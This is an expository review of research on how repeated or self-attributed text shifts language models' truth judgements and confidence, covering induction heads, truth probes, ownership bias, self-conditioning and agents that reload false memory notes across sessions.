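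The term weighted 0.2 in the formula keeps the trained model close to the original on ordinary prompts. The term weighted 0.8 penalises the model when a repeated table changes its answer. The formula doesn't specify which sources the model should trust, so the model keeps its existing preferences, good or bad, and learns not to change them because of repetition.

The researchers trained the model on 1,500 prompts that cited newspapers and named people, then tested it on government sources and social media users. They also included the credibility instruction in the test prompts. The table shows averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

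| Comparison | Effect of repetition before | Effect of repetition after | Source preference before | Source preference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

Training and the instruction together removed nearly four-fifths of the effect of repetition in both comparisons. They also weakened the model's preference for government information over unattributed information, and slightly strengthened its preference for government information over information from social media. The method worked for kinds of source that were absent from the training prompts, so what the model learned was not limited to newspapers.

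This is good evidence that training can make a model much less sensitive to copies, but weaker evidence that the same training would help an agent. Schuster and colleagues trained only one small model and tested it on the same kind of tables and multiple-choice questions they used in training. They point out that removing duplicate tables would also have solved the problem in their experiment. Real documents are harder because two passages can make the same claim in different words, and deleting one may remove an independent source.

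The training could also overcorrect. It made the model respond more similarly to two users who share a table and two users who each have their own. That is an improvement if the second table is just a copy, but a model with this training might also give too little weight to a second document whose author had checked the facts. Schuster and colleagues did not test it on such documents.

### Larger models and models that reason first

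None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026. Bouleimen and colleagues chose small models because they are fast enough for simulations with many agents. They call for tests of larger models and of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They piloted a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but dropped it because its long explanations exceeded the limit on reply length.

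The existing results don't show a simple relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility to repetition. GPT-4o resisted repeated falsehoods better than the smaller models in the same study, and among the Llama models, instructions restored the original ranking of sources only in the largest. But without those instructions, repetition affected all 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested, including those with 70 and 72 billion weights. GPT-5-nano showed no truth effect, but it differed from the other three models in that comparison in too many ways to tell why.

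Reasoning could weaken the effect of repetition if the model detected that two tables were identical and came from the same user. It could also strengthen the effect, because a model that restates a claim while reasoning adds more copies of it to its context window. Schuster and colleagues measured the answer probabilities before the models generated any text, so their experiment couldn't show either outcome.

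## What does repeated text do inside a language model?

A second copy of a sentence makes a language model more likely to produce the same words again. Researchers understand fairly well how this happens, at least in small models. But a sentence can become easier to predict without seeming any truer, so they know much less about why extra copies also changed some models' answers and truth ratings in experiments by Schuster and colleagues and by Bouleimen and colleagues.

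### How a model copies earlier text

A language model consists of layers, most of which contain several attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It gives each position a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes the information from those positions in proportion to their weights.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. They call the second head in the pair an induction head. Suppose the context window ends with the following text, and each word is one token:

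"The API rejects batches over 100 rows. The API rejects batches over"

The pair of heads then works as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, the first head copies information about each token into the next position. The position of "100" now carries a record that "over" came just before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "over", with those records. It gives most of its weight to the position of "100", where the record matches.
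3. The induction head raises the score of "100" as the next token.

These scores are called logits. Adding an amount δ to a token's logit multiplies the odds of that token by $e^{\delta}$. If "100" had a probability of 2 per cent and the induction head added 5 to its logit, the probability would rise to about 75 per cent.

Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. They can do this without any knowledge of the text's subject. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads behave this way. They also found that some of the same heads respond to looser matches, where the earlier text is only similar to the current text. An agent's reworded restatement might therefore have some of the effect of an exact copy.

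The evidence is strongest for small models. When Olsson and colleagues switched off a small model's induction heads, the model became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on somewhat larger models, using made-up token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, while a model with 3 billion weights still beat chance but did far worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

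Other components also take part in copying. According to the review *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), Hiraoka and Inui found "repetition neurons" in the middle and top layers of models. Those in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, and those in the top layers push the model to continue it. The same review reports that Doan and colleagues found that these neurons often amplify the signal from induction heads. Another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes induction heads as parts of larger circuits spread across several layers. The three steps above are therefore a simplified account of what happens in a large model.

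### One sentence, a hundred times

Before most of this work on larger models, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how a sentence's probability changes as it is repeated, to find out why models of the time often got stuck producing the same sentence. Their model had 750 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. When it always chose the most probable next token, about 14.5 per cent of the sentences it produced were duplicates, compared with 0.01 per cent in human text.

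Xu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of randomly chosen tokens. They repeated each one 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For "I love oranges", for example, they would compare

$$P(\text{oranges} \mid \text{I love}) \quad\text{with}\quad P(\text{oranges} \mid \text{I love oranges. I love})$$

In all three kinds of text, more than 90 per cent of tokens had a higher probability the second time the text appeared than the first. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability, so ordinary sentences approached their maximum probability faster than random strings. Sentences that a model writes itself tend to start with a high probability, which helps to explain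 why it gets stuck repeating them.

People's truth ratings and the wrong answers in Fastowski and Kasneci's trivia experiment also levelled off, but some levelling off is likely whatever the cause, because probabilities and ratings both have upper limits. The experiment placed the copies directly after one another. An agent's restatements are usually far apart and worded differently, so their effect on prediction could be much weaker.

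### From predicting a sentence to judging it

These results aren't evidence about belief, because repetition also made the random strings more probable, and a string of unrelated words can't be true or false. Similarly, if a window contains several copies of a denial, such as "It is false that the API rejects batches over 100 rows", an induction head can still promote "100" after "rejects batches over".

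The simplest way repetition could change a model's judgement of a claim is by giving the model more places to copy an answer from. If a developer asks, "What is the largest batch the API accepts?", the answer "100" already appears in the note, and each restatement repeats it. Copying could explain some of the wrong answers in the trivia experiment, where the false statement contained the wrong name. It explains answers to yes-or-no questions less well, because the note contains neither "yes" nor "no". Literal copying also can't fully explain the results of Schuster and colleagues, because their models had to answer with the letter A or B instead of the repeated date, so some further process must have connected the date to the letter.

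Another possibility is that copies of a claim take attention away from competing information. Suppose an attention head gives the same raw score to each copy of a claim and to one passage that contradicts it. With *n* copies, the claim's share of the head's attention is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The share is 50 per cent with one copy, 67 per cent with two and 91 per cent with ten. This calculation counts copies without regard to who wrote them, much as the models in Schuster and colleagues' study did. Real attention heads, however, don't give every copy the same score, and some of a model's many heads may respond to duplication itself.

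*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) provides behavioural evidence about such competition. It tested models that had to answer from a memory shared by several agents. The models gave only the false answer in 15 per cent of tests when the memory held one false claim and one true one, and in 42 per cent when it held three or more false claims and one true one. We would expect this if the extra claims drew attention away from the true one, but the result doesn't show where in the model the change occurred.

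The same study found that models asserted a single false claim 97 to 99 per cent of the time when nothing in memory contradicted it. Because the models had no other source, this rate measures how readily they repeat their memory more than how firmly they believe it. Still, one uncontested note can be enough to determine an agent's answer, and further copies could hardly raise the rate.

Researchers could test both explanations by switching off the relevant heads and checking whether repetition still changes truth ratings. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports experiments that switch off repetition neurons and induction heads, separately and together. The experiments examine how often models repeat themselves and how well they learn from examples, but not how they judge truth.

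### Internal signs of truth

Repetition might also change how a model represents the claim internally. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a truth probe, to tell true statements from false ones using these numbers. A typical probe calculates

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where *x* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from statements whose truth the researchers know. The list *w* defines a direction, and activations further along it count as "truer".

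A claim in the context window can change a probe's reading. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models one or more premises followed by a related statement. For one probe, trained without premises and tested on science questions, the average probability that a statement was true was 0.50 on its own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. Unrelated premises and premises made of random characters often moved individual readings by about as much, so these averages alone don't show that the model was using evidence sensibly. Probes trained on text with premises made smaller errors of this kind. Researchers who found that a second copy of a note raised a probe's reading would therefore need to check whether other text of the same length had the same effect.

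Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a prompt can make a model represent a false claim as true. For each of 24 false claims, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the one that worked best on Llama 3.3 70B. An ordinary truth probe then usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, except when the claim was absurd.

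The change was less complete than that result suggests. In a smaller Llama model, stricter probes could still distinguish most of the false claims from true statements. The larger model also often abandoned a claim when another model argued against it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompts produce shallow beliefs, though they caution that a probe might separate two groups of statements for reasons unrelated to truth. They used prompts far more persuasive than a one-line note and did not vary the number of copies.

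Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, a conversation in which another AI system came to claim that it was conscious. Afterwards, the probe scored false answers about Gemma's consciousness as more factual than the correct ones. Its readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, so the probe had not stopped working altogether.

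Lampinen and colleagues used a conversation in which two AI systems argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth with each speaker. A story about a conscious AI system changed the readings much less. The researchers conclude that the model was representing what was true for the role it was playing, and that its underlying knowledge had not changed. An agent that reads its own notes may similarly represent a claim as true within the task but not elsewhere. The study covered only a few conversations and did not establish what caused the changes.

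A change in these representations could still affect what a model does. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared models' activations when they were about to give true and false answers. Adding a passage of text usually increased the difference between the two sets of activations, and passages that contradicted what a model had learned changed the direction of that difference more than passages that agreed. Pushing the activations along that direction could reliably reverse the model's answers. If repeated copies of a claim pushed the activations the same way, repetition could affect the model's judgement of that claim. A direct test would measure the claim's position along that direction with one, two, five and ten copies in the context window, using unrelated text to keep the length constant.

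*Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closer to testing repetition, but only during training. It reports that further training on repeated falsehoods moved probability from correct answers to incorrect ones, often suddenly, and changed the models' internal representations. Because this training changed the models' weights, the results can't show what happens when an agent reads several copies of a claim in one context window, or one copy in each of many windows.

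### Is low surprisal like ease of reading?

On the fluency account, people take the ease of reading a repeated sentence as a sign that it is true. Models have a measurable counterpart to ease, called surprisal:

$$S = -\log_2 P(\text{token} \mid \text{earlier text})$$

Repetition makes text easier for a language model to predict. For example, a token with a probability of 2 per cent has a surprisal of 5.6 bits. If an earlier copy of the text raises that probability to 75 per cent, the surprisal falls to 0.4 bits.

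The comparison extends to belief only if the model also uses low surprisal as evidence of truth, which the experiments above don't show. A researcher can calculate surprisal from a model's output probabilities, but the model may not have access to that value when it later answers a question.

Truth probes may pick up something related to surprisal. Schouten and colleagues cite earlier work in which a probe's readings correlated with how common the words in a sentence were. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their stricter probes relied partly on whether text seemed normal or statistically typical. They suspect this came from the unusual wording of the documents they used to train false claims into a model. In both cases, the probe may have used a clue that the model does not use when judging truth.

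A better test would change surprisal without adding evidence. An experimenter could put several copies of a claim in a list labelled "false statements", which should make its wording easier to predict while giving the model a reason to reject it. If the model rated the claim as truer than it did with one copy under the same label, its rating would depend on something besides the stated evidence. Low surprisal could explain this, but the model might also have ignored the label.

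Xu and colleagues developed a training method to stop loops that could also help separate these explanations. They trained their model to give each token in a repeated sentence about half the probability it had in the previous copy, so repetition made the sentence less predictable. If a modern model trained this way still gave repeated claims higher truth ratings, low surprisal could not be the reason.

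## Do people and language models give extra weight to their own earlier statements?

People tend to become more confident in answers they have already given, and language models often give an answer more weight when the prompt presents it as their own. For models, how the text is presented seems to matter more than who actually wrote it. In one experiment, Gemma 3 resisted changing its first answer when the prompt called the answer its own, but not when the prompt attributed it to another model. How much a note influences an agent may therefore depend on the label and position the software gives the note in the context window.

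### Recalling a fact instead of reading it

Ozubko and Fugelsang tested whether people rely more on a fact when they have to remember it than when they can see it. They presented 24 statements as facts, whether or not they were true. Each one supported or undermined a particular conclusion. For example, "The life span of a dollar bill is 1 and 1/2 years" supports the conclusion "Paper money is usually replaced every couple of years".

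Participants rated the accuracy of each conclusion on a seven-point scale, using the facts as evidence. The researchers measured how far these ratings moved in the direction the fact supported, compared with ratings from people who had not seen the facts. The table compares the four groups, with differences measured in standard deviations.

| Group | People | Earlier readings of each fact | Fact visible during rating | Difference from control |
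|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47 | 0 | Yes | – |
| Two presentations | 91 | 1 | Yes | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Four presentations | 77 | 3 | Yes | 0.51 |
| Recall | 42 | 1 | No | 0.74 |

People in the recall group had read each fact only once, but the facts influenced their ratings at least as much as those of people who saw each fact four times. They later recognised 93 per cent of the facts and mistook only 2 per cent of new statements for old ones, so they had not forgotten much.

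Ozubko and Fugelsang suggest that people process a fact more easily when it is already in memory than when they read it on a screen. They connect this with earlier findings that information convinces people more easily when they produce it themselves. But people in the recall group may also have remembered a simpler version of each fact, such as "most homes" instead of "80 per cent", and so drawn a stronger conclusion than the fact supported. They also had to work out which of the 24 facts was relevant, and that effort could have made the fact seem more important.

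The researchers told every group to treat the facts as true, so the ratings measure how much people used a fact, not how strongly they believed it. *Believable But Not Memorable* (Ozubko, 2007) reports three experiments in which relying on memory increased the influence of believable evidence but not of unbelievable evidence, even though people remembered the unbelievable evidence better.

An agent that loads a note has the exact wording in its context window, so it is more like the participants who could see the fact than those who had to recall it. The participants also hadn't written any of the statements, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people give extra weight to statements they wrote themselves.

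### Giving the same answer again

Witnesses to an event produce their own statements. For *Repeated postevent questioning can lead to elevated levels of eyewitness confidence* (1996), Shaw and McClure staged an interruption in a college classroom and then questioned the students who had seen it. In the first experiment, 57 students answered questions five times over five weeks. In the second, 79 students answered three times over five days. The last session mixed questions the students had answered before with new ones.

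The students were more confident in their answers to the repeated questions than to the new ones, but no more accurate. This is closer to an agent restating a claim than rereading one, because the students had to produce an answer each time.

The design can't distinguish between several explanations. The students practiced retrieving the answer in every session, and they may have taken the growing ease of retrieval as a sign that the answer was right. Or they may have felt committed to an answer once they had given it to a questioner. A useful comparison group would hear their first answers read back several times without having to answer again. If their confidence rose just as much, repetition alone could explain the result.

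In 1978, Higgins and Rholes studied what happens when people slant a description to suit a listener. Participants read an essay about a man called Donald, then described him to someone who supposedly knew him and had to guess who he was. People tend to describe someone more favourably to a listener who likes him. The participants' memories of Donald later shifted in the same direction as their descriptions.

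The shift in memory disappeared when participants expected to describe Donald but never did, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to cause it. Producing the description mattered, but this involves effort and commitment as well as exposure to one's own words. Later researchers have also emphasised the social side of the exchange, since a speaker may come to share the listener's view.

None of these three studies had people write down a false claim and reread it later, which would be the closest human match to an agent rereading its own note. To separate the effect of writing from the effect of rereading, such an experiment would need at least three groups. One would write a claim and reread it, another would write it but not reread it, and a third would reread a claim someone else had written.

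### Three reasons a model might favour its own text

A model with fixed parameters doesn't carry effort or commitment from one context window to the next, so any extra weight it gives to its own text must come from what is in the current window. This could happen in at least three ways.

The model might recognise its own style and treat familiar-sounding text as more reliable. If so, replacing the text with another model's version of the same claim should reduce the effect, even if the label stays the same.

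A language model might simply continue a pattern, so that a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. This should happen even on new questions, where the model has not given an earlier answer.

Alternatively, a model might give extra weight to whatever the prompt labels as its own. The label can be a phrase such as "your answer", but it can also be the turn in which the text appears. Chat systems divide the text in the window into turns and mark each one as coming from the user or the model, so an answer placed in the model's turn is labeled as the model's own even if the model didn't produce it. If labels matter, moving the same words to a different turn should change the model's confidence in them.

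### Showing or hiding a first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing its first answer makes a model less likely to change it. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described advice from another model, which could match the first answer, contradict it or offer no answer, and stated that adviser's accuracy, between 50 and 100 per cent. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answers.

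Most of the analysis concerns a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of these conditions. It changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, the model never changed its answer.

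Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence from the answer probabilities. Models often assign probabilities that are too extreme, so the researchers divided the logits by a number τ before converting them:

$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the logit for option *i*. For Gemma, confidence matched accuracy most closely when τ was 3.3. If one option's logit is 5 higher than the other's, the unadjusted probability is over 99 per cent, while the adjusted confidence is about 82 per cent.

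Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, even though the answer gave the model essentially no new information. With no advice and the first answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly the level calculated with Bayes' theorem, so the increase made it overconfident.

A larger Gemma model, GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias. When the first answer was shown, the larger Gemma changed its answer 16.7 percentage points less often, and GPT-4o 15.3 points less often. These models are no longer current, but the size of the effect in all of them suggests that it isn't limited to one small model.

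### Stubborn, but easily contradicted

A model that holds on to its own answer could still give it up when another source disagrees. If a model has confidence *p* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *q* picks the other option, Bayes' theorem gives its new confidence as

$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

If a model is 75 per cent confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to about 56 per cent. But Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice reduced its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have. At that ratio, confidence in this example would fall to about 27 per cent. Advice that agreed with the model changed its confidence by roughly the right amount.

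The model therefore overrated an answer that it could see was its own, but it also overreacted to disagreement. The balance between these opposing biases differed between models. When given opposing advice, GPT-4o changed its answer in 87.9 per cent of trials if that answer was hidden and in 83.8 per cent if it was visible, so the advice almost cancelled the effect of seeing the answer.

If the agent later reads documentation that gives a limit of 500 rows, it may well abandon its note about the 100-row limit, even if it had become overconfident in that note. The more serious problem is that an agent may never see anything that contradicts the note.

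### Copying, context or ownership?

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why a visible answer had so much influence. The first tested whether the model was copying its earlier answer regardless of the question. They asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time and its own correct answer 8.8 per cent of the time. Its final answers therefore still depended on the question, at least when the question was easy. Copying could play a larger role when the model can't answer reliably, as with the latitude of an obscure city.

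Another possible explanation was that the model favours anything in its context window over knowledge stored in its weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the context window too. The model's behaviour barely changed. It switched answers in 17.2 per cent of trials when its first answer was visible and in 33.2 per cent when that answer was hidden.

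The third experiment provides the best evidence on whether the model gives extra weight to an answer because it is its own. The researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The model then changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33.2 per cent) as when it was hidden (31.3 per cent).

Gemma stuck to its own earlier answer, which gave it no new information, and seemed to give no weight to the other model's answer. This is the reverse of what Bayes' theorem recommends, because another model's answer is evidence if that model does better than guessing.

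Recognition does not easily explain this result, because an answer such as "My answer is b" contains almost no style to recognise. Pattern continuation alone does not easily explain it either, because it should not depend on who the prompt credits with the answer. The label appears to have made the difference, but changing it also changed the task. In one version the model could revise its own answer, and in the other it could correct someone else's, which may have encouraged more changes.

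### The same answer in a different turn

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six models a multiple-choice question and one possible answer, placed in either the model's turn or the user's. They then asked each model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

The researchers measured the model's confidence in three ways. The first was answer probability, the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was right. In the other two, the model stated its confidence, either as a percentage or as a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to a number. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer was in the model's turn.

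| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

Every difference was positive and statistically significant. Larger models were not consistently less affected. The larger Llama model's stated confidence hardly changed, while the larger Qwen model's changed more than the smaller Qwen model's.

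The two measures of confidence can also show very different amounts of bias in the same model. For the larger Qwen model, the probability of "true" was only 7 points higher in the model's turn, but its stated percentage was 35 points higher. A developer who relied on an agent's stated confidence could therefore see a much larger bias than one who used the answer probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, although most of the answers weren't really the models' own. The researchers put each of the four options into the model's turn, including those it would probably have rejected, and its confidence still rose. This is strong evidence that the effect doesn't depend on whether the model actually wrote the answer, and it makes recognition an unlikely explanation.

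The experiment can't show whether models trust themselves too much or users too little. A user who offers an answer and asks whether it is right may seem unsure of it. A third version, with the answer in a neutral document, would help distinguish between these explanations. The bias also explains only part of why chat models are overconfident. In an earlier part of the study, the training that turns a base model into an assistant increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and adding the chat format increased it by less than 3 more.

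### When errors lead to more errors

The studies above asked models about an answer they could already see. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examined whether earlier mistakes make a model more likely to make new ones.

They gave models a simple task that could run for many turns. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total:

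$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t]$$

Here $S_t$ is the total after turn *t*, and $D[k_t]$ is the number for that turn's word. The researchers wrote artificial histories for the models and controlled what share of the earlier totals was wrong. They counted a new step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the correct total was 40 but the history showed 52, a model that added −15 and answered 37 counted as correct. A drop in accuracy therefore couldn't come simply from carrying an old mistake forward.

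When histories were the same length, the models were less accurate at turn 100 if the history contained more errors. Some models also became less accurate as the history grew longer, even when it contained no errors. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a correct history, but did worse when the history contained errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-filled history with more errors, and they link this to 2023 work by Zhang and colleagues on how hallucinations "snowball". This explanation fits the result well, because each turn required a new sum that the model had not already answered. Trust in its earlier totals wouldn't explain why it added the next number incorrectly.

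The result still doesn't show that the errors had to be the model's own to cause new ones. The researchers wrote the false histories and always put them in the model's turns. If the same wrong totals in a user's turns caused as many new errors, "self-conditioning" would just be one case of models imitating whatever text is in their context.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those totals, which may be why. But Kumaran and colleagues found that o1-preview, which also reasons before it answers, was less likely to change its earlier answer when it could see that answer. The two results come from different models and tasks, but they suggest that a model that reasons before answering can stop imitating old mistakes and still favour an answer labelled as its own.

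Self-conditioning may also affect agents. Sinha and colleagues read through annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of them resembled self-conditioning. They could not remove the earlier mistakes and rerun those tasks, so some of the agents may have failed repeatedly simply because the task was too hard.

The note about the 100-row limit is a single mistaken belief, so these results give little reason to expect that it would make the agent worse at unrelated work. A notes file with many careless guesses, however, might lead the agent to write more of them.

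### An argument from an earlier session

An agent's note comes from an earlier context window, whereas the answers in these experiments appeared in the current conversation. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) came closer to the agent's situation. They had a model write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the same model the question in a fresh session without the argument. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument and asked again.

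In one condition, the argument had no named source. In the other, the prompt added that "this reasoning was produced by you in a separate earlier session". The table shows how often each model then gave up its correct answer.

| Model | No source named (%) | Labelled as the model's own (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 | +4.6 |
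| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 | +2.9 |

With the label, all seven models changed their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The smallest Llama model had almost no room for an increase because it nearly always changed its answer even without the label. The researchers switched off reasoning in all the models, so these figures may not apply to agents that reason before they answer.

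Recognition can't explain these differences, since the model had written the argument in both conditions and only the label changed. Nikeghbal and colleagues also tested arguments by other models without naming a source. Differences between the models being challenged accounted for 76.7 per cent of the variation in how often answers changed, and differences between the models that wrote the arguments accounted for 12.0 per cent. A special preference for a model's own writing would mostly appear in the remaining 11 per cent or so, which limits how large its effect could be but doesn't rule it out.

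The comparison lacks a condition in which the prompt attributes the argument to another model or a person. Perhaps any named source would have made it more persuasive. The label also misled the models by implying that they had considered the same question before and reached a different conclusion, when in fact the researchers had told them to argue for a wrong answer. A model with no memory of that session might reasonably become less confident in its current answer.

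*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) also provides evidence that labels matter, though it measured preferences instead of beliefs about facts. Researchers told GPT-4o and a Gemini model that they were either ChatGPT or Gemini, then had them evaluate job candidates or software associated with one of the two. In 20 of 24 tests, the model rated the option that matched its assigned identity significantly higher. That identity was sometimes false, so the models can't have been relying only on recognizing their own text or products.

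### Does an agent treat an old note as its own?

These experiments suggest which cues an agent is likely to use when deciding how much to trust a note that software has reloaded into its context window, though they did not test such notes. The agent can judge the note only by its style, its position in the window and any attached label, and the evidence for an effect is weakest for style.

Software often loads notes into the developer's instructions, the user's message or a tool result. None of these is the model's own turn, so the note wouldn't get the boost in confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for answers placed in that turn. A heading such as "Notes you wrote in earlier sessions" could still make the agent more likely to accept the claim about the 100-row limit, as a similar label did in the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues. A plain heading such as "Notes" might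 have less effect. If the notes are in the developer's instructions, the agent might also trust them because it thinks the developer wrote them.

When the agent copies the claim into its plan for the day, the new copy appears in the model's own turn, even if the original note did not. The agent could then become more confident for two reasons, because the window contains another copy and because that copy appears to be its own statement. A developer could separate these effects by adding the same extra sentence to the user's turn in some windows and to the model's turn in others. If the agent's confidence increased only when the sentence was in the model's turn, the number of copies would not be the cause.

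## Does the pressure grow when an agent reloads the same note in every context window?

Reloading a note does not by itself make a model with fixed weights more confident in it. The 200th reload has the same effect as the first because the model hasn't changed in between. A false note can still gain influence if the agent writes more copies of the claim, drops the words that marked it as a guess, or avoids the action that would disprove it, or if developers train a later version of the model on the agent's transcripts. Studies of agents that work through many context windows show that false notes can persist and do harm, but they haven't measured whether an unchanged note gains influence with each reload.

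### Why the 200th reading is like the first

When Hassan and Barber's participants read a statement for the ninth time, they still carried some trace of the eight earlier readings. A language model's answer depends only on its weights and the text in its context window. If *θ* stands for the weights and *W* for the text, the answer probability for the claim is

$$P_\theta(\text{yes} \mid W)$$

If the weights and the text are the same in window 2 and window 200, this probability is the same too, because the formula has no term for the agent's history. Griffin and colleagues were therefore certain that an experiment with two separate prompts would show no illusory truth effect in GPT-3.

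This argument is based on how models work, and it assumes that the model and the text it reads stay the same in every window. Over 200 windows, a provider might replace the model with a newer version. The software might also load different notes next to the claim, and Bouleimen and colleagues found that surrounding posts strongly affected models' ratings. Models also usually choose their words partly at random. These differences could make the agent more confident in some windows than in others, but they are no reason to expect confidence to rise steadily with the number of reloads.

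The software around the model can keep a history even though the model does not. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a memory system, adapted from one called AutoRefine, that scores each note by how often it has accompanied success. If the software has loaded a note *n* times and the agent succeeded on *s* of those occasions, the score is

$$\frac{s}{n + 0.001} \times \log(1+n)$$

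Every second round, the software deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the notes that it has loaded at least three times. The note about the 100-row limit would score well, because exports in small batches succeed whether or not the limit exists. Its score (using natural logarithms) would be 1.4 after three successful loads and 5.3 after 200. The software would become less and less likely to delete the note, but the model's confidence in the claim would stay the same because the model never sees the score.

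An error that stays the same size can still become expensive. If the note costs the agent one unnecessary call per window, it wastes 200 calls in 200 windows. On the other hand, each window gives the agent another chance to discover the mistake. If it has a probability *q* of testing and correcting the note in any one window, the note's chance of surviving 200 windows is

$$(1-q)^{200}$$

That is 13 per cent if *q* is 1 per cent, and 82 per cent if *q* is 0.1 per cent. So a false note can survive for months without becoming more convincing, probably because the agent almost never tests it or doesn't correct it afterwards.

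### From one copy to eleven

Suppose the agent restates the 100-row limit in a progress summary once every 20 windows, and the software keeps those summaries and loads them with the original note. After *w* windows, the number of copies is

$$C(w) = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{w}{20} \right\rfloor$$

After 200 windows, there are 11 copies, although the evidence still supports only the 80 per cent confidence assumed earlier.

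How confident the agent becomes depends on how much each copy adds, which nobody has measured for notes like this one. The table compares two assumptions. With a constant gain, every extra copy adds 0.3 to the log odds of the claim. With a diminishing gain, the first extra copy adds 0.3 and each later copy adds half as much as the one before. The starting confidence and both gains are invented for the example.

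| Windows completed | Copies | Confidence with reloads only | With a constant gain per copy | With a diminishing gain per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 80.0% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| 40 | 3 | 80.0% | 87.9% | 86.3% |
| 100 | 6 | 80.0% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| 200 | 11 | 80.0% | 98.8% | 87.9% |

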